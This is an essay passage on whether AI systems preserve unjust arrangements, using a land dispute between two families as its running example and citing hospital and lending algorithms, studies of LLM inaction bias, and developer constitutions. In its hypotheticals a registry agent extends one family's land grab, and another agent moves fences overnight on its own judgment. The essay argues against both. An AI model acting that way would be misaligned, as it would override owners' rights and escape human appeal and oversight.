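Two families in the valley wanted the same 60 acres, and family A got them because it had more force. An algorithm that treats the valley as the work of one person, Alice, will infer that she prefers A to have 100 acres. If it also knew that A had 40 acres two generations ago, it might make a worse inference. Just as the apple-picking robot continued the task it thought Alice had begun, a registry agent might conclude that its job is to get A the last 10 acres too.

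An algorithm could instead model two families with different wishes and different amounts of power. The fence would then be evidence that A wanted it and that B could not stop it. But the algorithm would need to know how much power each family had, which it could learn from the history but not from the present state of the fields. Mill's point about silence applies here too, because B's staying off the land reveals very little about what B wants.

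Asking everybody would avoid this mistake but create other problems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that people's preferences can be incomplete and change, and that a single system trying to maximise everyone's preferences would face the problem Hayek saw in central planning. The village would still have to decide whether A's wish to keep stolen land should count.

### Do working systems favour what exists?

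An AI system can preserve an unjust arrangement even if nobody has given it a reference state. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. The predictions were fairly accurate, but the health system had been spending less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated the Black patients as needing less. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

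Zhang and Hosoi (2024) use a model of mortgage lending in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* to show that an accurate and impartial rule can still increase inequality. Borrowers who pay on time become more secure, those who pay late become less secure, and applicants the lender turns down stay where they are. Suppose that paying on time raises a person's chance of repaying the next loan by 0.1 and paying late lowers it by 0.2. On average, someone with a 90 per cent chance would rise to 97 per cent and someone with a 70 per cent chance to 71, so the gap between them would grow from 20 points to 26.

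If the lender refuses both, the gap stays at 20 and nobody gains. Zhang and Hosoi prove that, under certain conditions, a lender who applies one cut-off to everyone can narrow the gap only by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. A lender who insists on Pareto optimal policies therefore can't reduce the inequality. Zhang and Hosoi suggest changing the consequences of late payment. If the penalty for paying late were only 0.1, the gap in this example would grow to 24 points. If only the poorer borrower were exempt from the penalty, the gap would stay at 20 and both would gain.

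The sociologist Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, argues that AI systems generally tend to preserve existing social conditions. He thinks data scientists who try to be neutral end up taking those conditions for granted, so that people who want to change them have to justify themselves. This is Sunstein's complaint about status quo neutrality applied to software. Zajko does not measure this tendency, and he says that some of the existing order is worth keeping.

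Language models may also favour inaction when people ask them for moral advice. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported four studies of this in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. In the first, they gave 22 dilemmas to several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. But when the choice was between breaking a moral rule for a greater benefit and doing nothing, the models usually favoured doing nothing, and more strongly than people did.

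The second study, with 474 participants, found the same bias and also found that most models leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A third study, with 491 participants, found both biases in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. In the fourth, the researchers compared models before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, and concluded that fine-tuning was the likely source of the biases.

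Companies have since replaced the models in these studies. Also, a bias towards inaction isn't always a bias towards the status quo. A model that leans towards "no" may give that answer both when B asks whether the village should leave the land with A and when A asks whether the village should return it to B. Whoever words the question then has an advantage, and that will often be the people already in power.

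### What the developers' documents say

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its language model, Claude, to behave. It asks Claude to take special care not to damage the mechanisms that support good government, public discussion and decision-making. It also says Claude may help people improve these mechanisms, and that the aim goes beyond preserving the status quo. The defence here rests mostly on stability and covers rules and procedures, so it protects A's 60 acres only if the courts do.

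The passage on power works similarly. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people gained power through a process widely seen as fair, whether others can still check or undo that power, and whether they are open about it. The first question is close to the defence from consent. The second would count against a good deal of existing power, including that of Chile's appointed senators.

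Anthropic also describes Claude as a newcomer to the world, who should respect what it has inherited and can't replace. This is close to Burke's view, and the concern for what can't be replaced is close to Cohen's. When Claude thinks it has found something wrong, Anthropic wants it to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action by itself. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude often knows little about the wider situation, can't always check what people tell it, and may be the target of a deception. This is the argument from limited knowledge, but it rests on the reformer's ignorance and doesn't assume that old institutions are wise.

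Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed on political questions, like a judge or a civil servant, and not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues. This mainly applies where reasonable people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is unclear. When the facts are plain, Claude shouldn't pretend the two sides are equal. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the models behind ChatGPT should describe the significant positions fairly from an objective point of view, but clearly call fundamental human rights violations such as slavery wrong.

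Both companies therefore base their neutrality on uncertainty and limit that neutrality where there is little uncertainty. That limit is right, but it leaves out many cases. Everyone agrees about what happened in the valley, but a chatbot may still treat land restitution as a divisive political issue and give equal room to A's and B's arguments.

The Model Spec also tells models to stay within the scope their users have agreed to and to limit side effects, especially irreversible ones. This is close to the permission rule, with an added emphasis on reversibility.

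### Caution and lock-in

The best reason to stop AI systems from correcting injustices on their own is the scale of their mistakes. A village clerk who misjudges one land dispute in 50 harms a few families, and the clerk in the next village will make different mistakes. If one model ran the registers of 5,000 villages with 10 disputes each, the same error rate would lead to 1,000 wrong decisions. Many would be wrong in the same way, perhaps always against families whose deeds are in a minority language. Anthropic's constitution similarly says that copies of a model tend to make the same choices, so their mistakes add up.

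The other reason concerns authority. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that people must be able to challenge important decisions through recognised procedures, and that even a technically correct decision by an AI loses legitimacy without due process. If the agent moved the fences overnight, B would get its land back, but nobody could have questioned the agent's reasons, and A could not appeal if the agent took 70 acres by mistake. This is Buchanan's question about who is to impose a change, and it raises a stronger objection to a machine than to a parliament, because voters can remove a parliament.

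These are reasons against reform by machines, but machines can also make injustice last longer. Buchanan thought the rising cost of enforcement would give privileged groups a reason to renegotiate. That cost has been one of the main pressures for reform, and AI could remove it. For example, if drones guard A's fence for almost nothing, A has no reason to offer B anything.

Enforcement has also depended on people who could refuse. On the night of 9 November 1989, a crowd gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin, and the officer in charge, Harald Jäger, opened the gate without clear orders. A system built to keep the border as it was would have kept the gate shut. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, partly because such seizures used to need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. The same reasoning applies when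 someone needs help to keep power they seized long ago, though a model that deferred to existing institutions might not recognise such a case.

AI systems could also entrench beliefs. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues suggest that language models learn people's opinions, repeat them to millions of users, and then learn them again from what those users write. They found lasting drops in the diversity of what people wrote to ChatGPT after the release of new versions. This fits their hypothesis, but the drops could have other causes, such as a change in who was using ChatGPT.

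The case for caution and the case against lock-in conflict less than they seem to. An agent can leave the decision about the 60 acres to the court and still tell B that the deed exists, give both families the same help with their arguments, and report its own errors. Neither case justifies helping A's side more than B's. The village should also be able to change the agent's instructions by an ordinary vote, and A shouldn't appoint the engineer.
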